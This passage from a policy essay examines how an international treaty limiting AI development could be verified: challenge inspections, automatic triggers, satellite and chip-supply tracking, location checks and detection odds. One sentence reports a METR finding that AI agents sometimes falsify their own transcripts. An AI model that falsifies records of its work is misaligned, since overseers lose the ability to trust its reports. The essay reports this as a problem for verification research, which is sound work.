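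The accuser also has to present evidence, which may reveal how it was spying. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. Tucker thought inspectors were more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies than a filled chemical weapon, and a government can argue about discrepancies for years.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. A state can ask the convention's council to clarify a doubtful situation, and can call for a special session of all members if the answer doesn't satisfy it within 60 days. After chemical attacks in Syria, the United Nations and the convention's own inspectorate set up separate investigations. An American-led coalition bombed Syria in April 2018, a week after an attack at Douma. Greengarden (2019) argued in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the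 Chemical Weapons Convention* that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

Bertha adds that the longer governments leave the right unused, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more people will expect from it. This gives a government that would be embarrassed by an inconclusive result another reason to wait. The right may still have deterred some violations, but no one can tell from the record whether it did.

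British officials who ran practice inspections found that they could allow some access to any building, however secret, but that the host needed to prepare carefully. Inspectors also became suspicious of hosts who were too helpful. A real inspection may last only 84 hours, including nights, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. At an AI laboratory, inspectors would have enough time to count chips and hash many of the files, but far too little to read them all.

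Article X would allow an AI challenge inspection only if a majority of the treaty's executive council approved it. The host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials could meanwhile inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. These exit checks would be a good way to stop someone from removing racks of chips, but they would not stop staff inside from deleting files.

### Automatic triggers

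An agreement could get around governments' reluctance by having anomalies in chip use trigger inspections automatically. No government would then have to make an accusation or reveal its spies. Separate proposals already contain parts of this idea. Wasil and colleagues describe chips that would automatically report unauthorised use, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspectors to follow up anomalies found by remote monitoring. The agreement would have to specify which anomalies led to an inspection.

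False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 monitored data centres and software checks each one monthly. If 1 per cent of the 12,000 checks a year produce a false alarm, inspectors will make 120 unnecessary visits. Article X allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the council changes the limit. Even if there were no real violations, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.17 per cent for inspectors to stay within that limit. If they wasted too many visits, they might also start to dismiss alarms that deserved attention.

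An automatic trigger would also work only where inspectors already had sensors or access to the chips. It could alert them when a declared chip stopped reporting, but it would receive no readings from a site they didn't know existed.

### Satellites and spies

American and Soviet or Russian arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed verification by national technical means and barred either side from interfering with them. A similar rule in Article X also bans deliberate concealment from such monitoring.

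Satellites are good at finding large data centres because these need a lot of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that detection is fairly reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough to run around 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They cite a program that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but smaller data centres are plausibly harder to spot, since one with 1,000 H100s uses much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

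The MIRI draft agreement would require monitoring of any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find only groups at least 625 times as large, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. Electricity records have a similar limit, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as a small data centre. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

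Analysts who find a data centre may still not know what it is for. According to 404 Media, the research group Epoch AI, which maps data centres from satellite pictures and public documents, says that even a perfect analysis of a site could leave the group "in the dark about who uses it".

Customs records might show that a region was importing more chips than its declared data centres needed, and bank records might show who had paid for them. Intelligence agents could intercept messages or recruit someone in an undeclared project. Inspectors could also read scientific papers, as the IAEA's analysts do, because people who oppose the restrictions may publish their work openly.

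Intelligence is hard to share, however. Baker and colleagues note that other parties can't easily verify it. A government might withhold its best evidence to protect a source, or exaggerate weak evidence because it already wants to leave the agreement. Inspectors would need to check any intelligence against other sources, as they did with tips about Iraq.

### Following chips from the factory

AI Frontiers argues that a large AI project would be hard to hide because so few companies can make the chips. Inspectors would collect production and sales records from the main suppliers and compare them with the computing power that known projects declare. They would use satellite pictures and electricity data as an extra check.

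The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

The 1987 missile treaty is a good precedent for watching what leaves a factory. Under it, thirty American inspectors spent thirteen years checking every truck that left the Soviet plant at Votkinsk (Uppsala University, 2026). Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to count them on the production line and track each one by serial number to the data centre that installed it.

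This would work better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably spread among many owners, but a hidden group of 10,000, only 0.05 per cent of the world total, could exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month at the speeds assumed earlier.

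Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is actively hiding it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The AI Frontiers argument is therefore probably right about the very largest projects but weaker for a training run just above a cap.

Inspectors could also check where chips are after they are sold. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, favour measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of that computer. But MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods warns that current chips are not secure enough to prevent a well-equipped attacker from faking the answer. The check also doesn't show what the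 chip is being used for.

A perfect count of large data centres would still miss much of the research, since Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed no more than roughly eight H100 chips to develop. Scher considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, but that does not mean they could find every small experiment.

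### When AI systems do the research

Today a secret project needs both chips and skilled researchers, who may talk to friends or former colleagues about the work or come to regret it. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If they did all of it, a project would need only chips and a capable model. In the earlier calculation, reducing the number of people who know about the project from 200 to 20 would lower the chance of a whistleblower from 87 to 18 per cent.

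Interviews would also be less useful, because the few people still involved might not understand the research in detail. Satellites would be no better at finding a small data centre. Restricting access to the weights of capable models would help only until a model's weights leaked.

Automating AI research could make inspections easier if the work runs on monitored chips. A human researcher may solve a problem in their head and leave no record, but an AI system does its work on a chip, where inspectors could log its inputs and outputs. Software could then search the logs for banned research. Scher also thinks closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

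*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The devices would hash everything that passed, and inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash. They would therefore not have to decide in advance which conversations with an AI system might matter.

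Inspectors would still have to interpret what the system had written, and a user might phrase a request so that the software didn't recognise it as research. METR's investigation also found that AI agents sometimes falsify their own transcripts. The approach depends on finding the chips first, and Scher thinks monitoring would have to cover nearly all relevant chips to provide much confidence, because running a model takes relatively few.

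Automation therefore helps inspectors most at declared sites, where they already have other evidence. At hidden sites, it would weaken their best methods. An agreement would be easier to verify if it took effect before AI systems could do most of the research, since a secret project would still need experts.

### How much detection is enough?

A government may abandon plans for a secret project if the risk of discovery is high enough, even if discovery is not certain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for verifying how data centres use their chips, relies on this kind of deterrence, although it does not cover undiscovered data centres.

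The chance of detection needed to deter a hidden project depends on what the government stands to gain and lose, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. The chance must be above 20 per cent if the loss from being caught in time is four times the gain from success, and above 50 per cent if the two are equal.

Several weak methods could together reach the lower figure. If whistleblowers have a 15 per cent chance of exposing a project, and satellites and chip records have 10 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

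1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 31 per cent,

as long as they are independent. For small projects they may not be, because a project with few chips also tends to have few staff and use little power.

Inspectors also have to find an undeclared project early enough for their government to respond. Say they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, and their government needs three months to act. If the project takes two years, they have 21 months to find it and a 66 per cent chance of succeeding. If AI systems shorten the project to six months, they have only three months, and the chance falls to 14 per cent. That would be too low to deter the rival government even if the penalty for being caught were four times as large as the gain from success.

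Scher expects a credible legal ban to cut total effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative. The estimate is more plausible for companies and academics than for a secret state programme, because the government would protect the programme's staff.

Governments could make the consequences of being caught hiding research more severe by agreeing on penalties in advance, such as cutting off chip supplies. But they would have to be willing to impose them on a powerful state, perhaps based on a whistleblower's account and unexplained electricity use.
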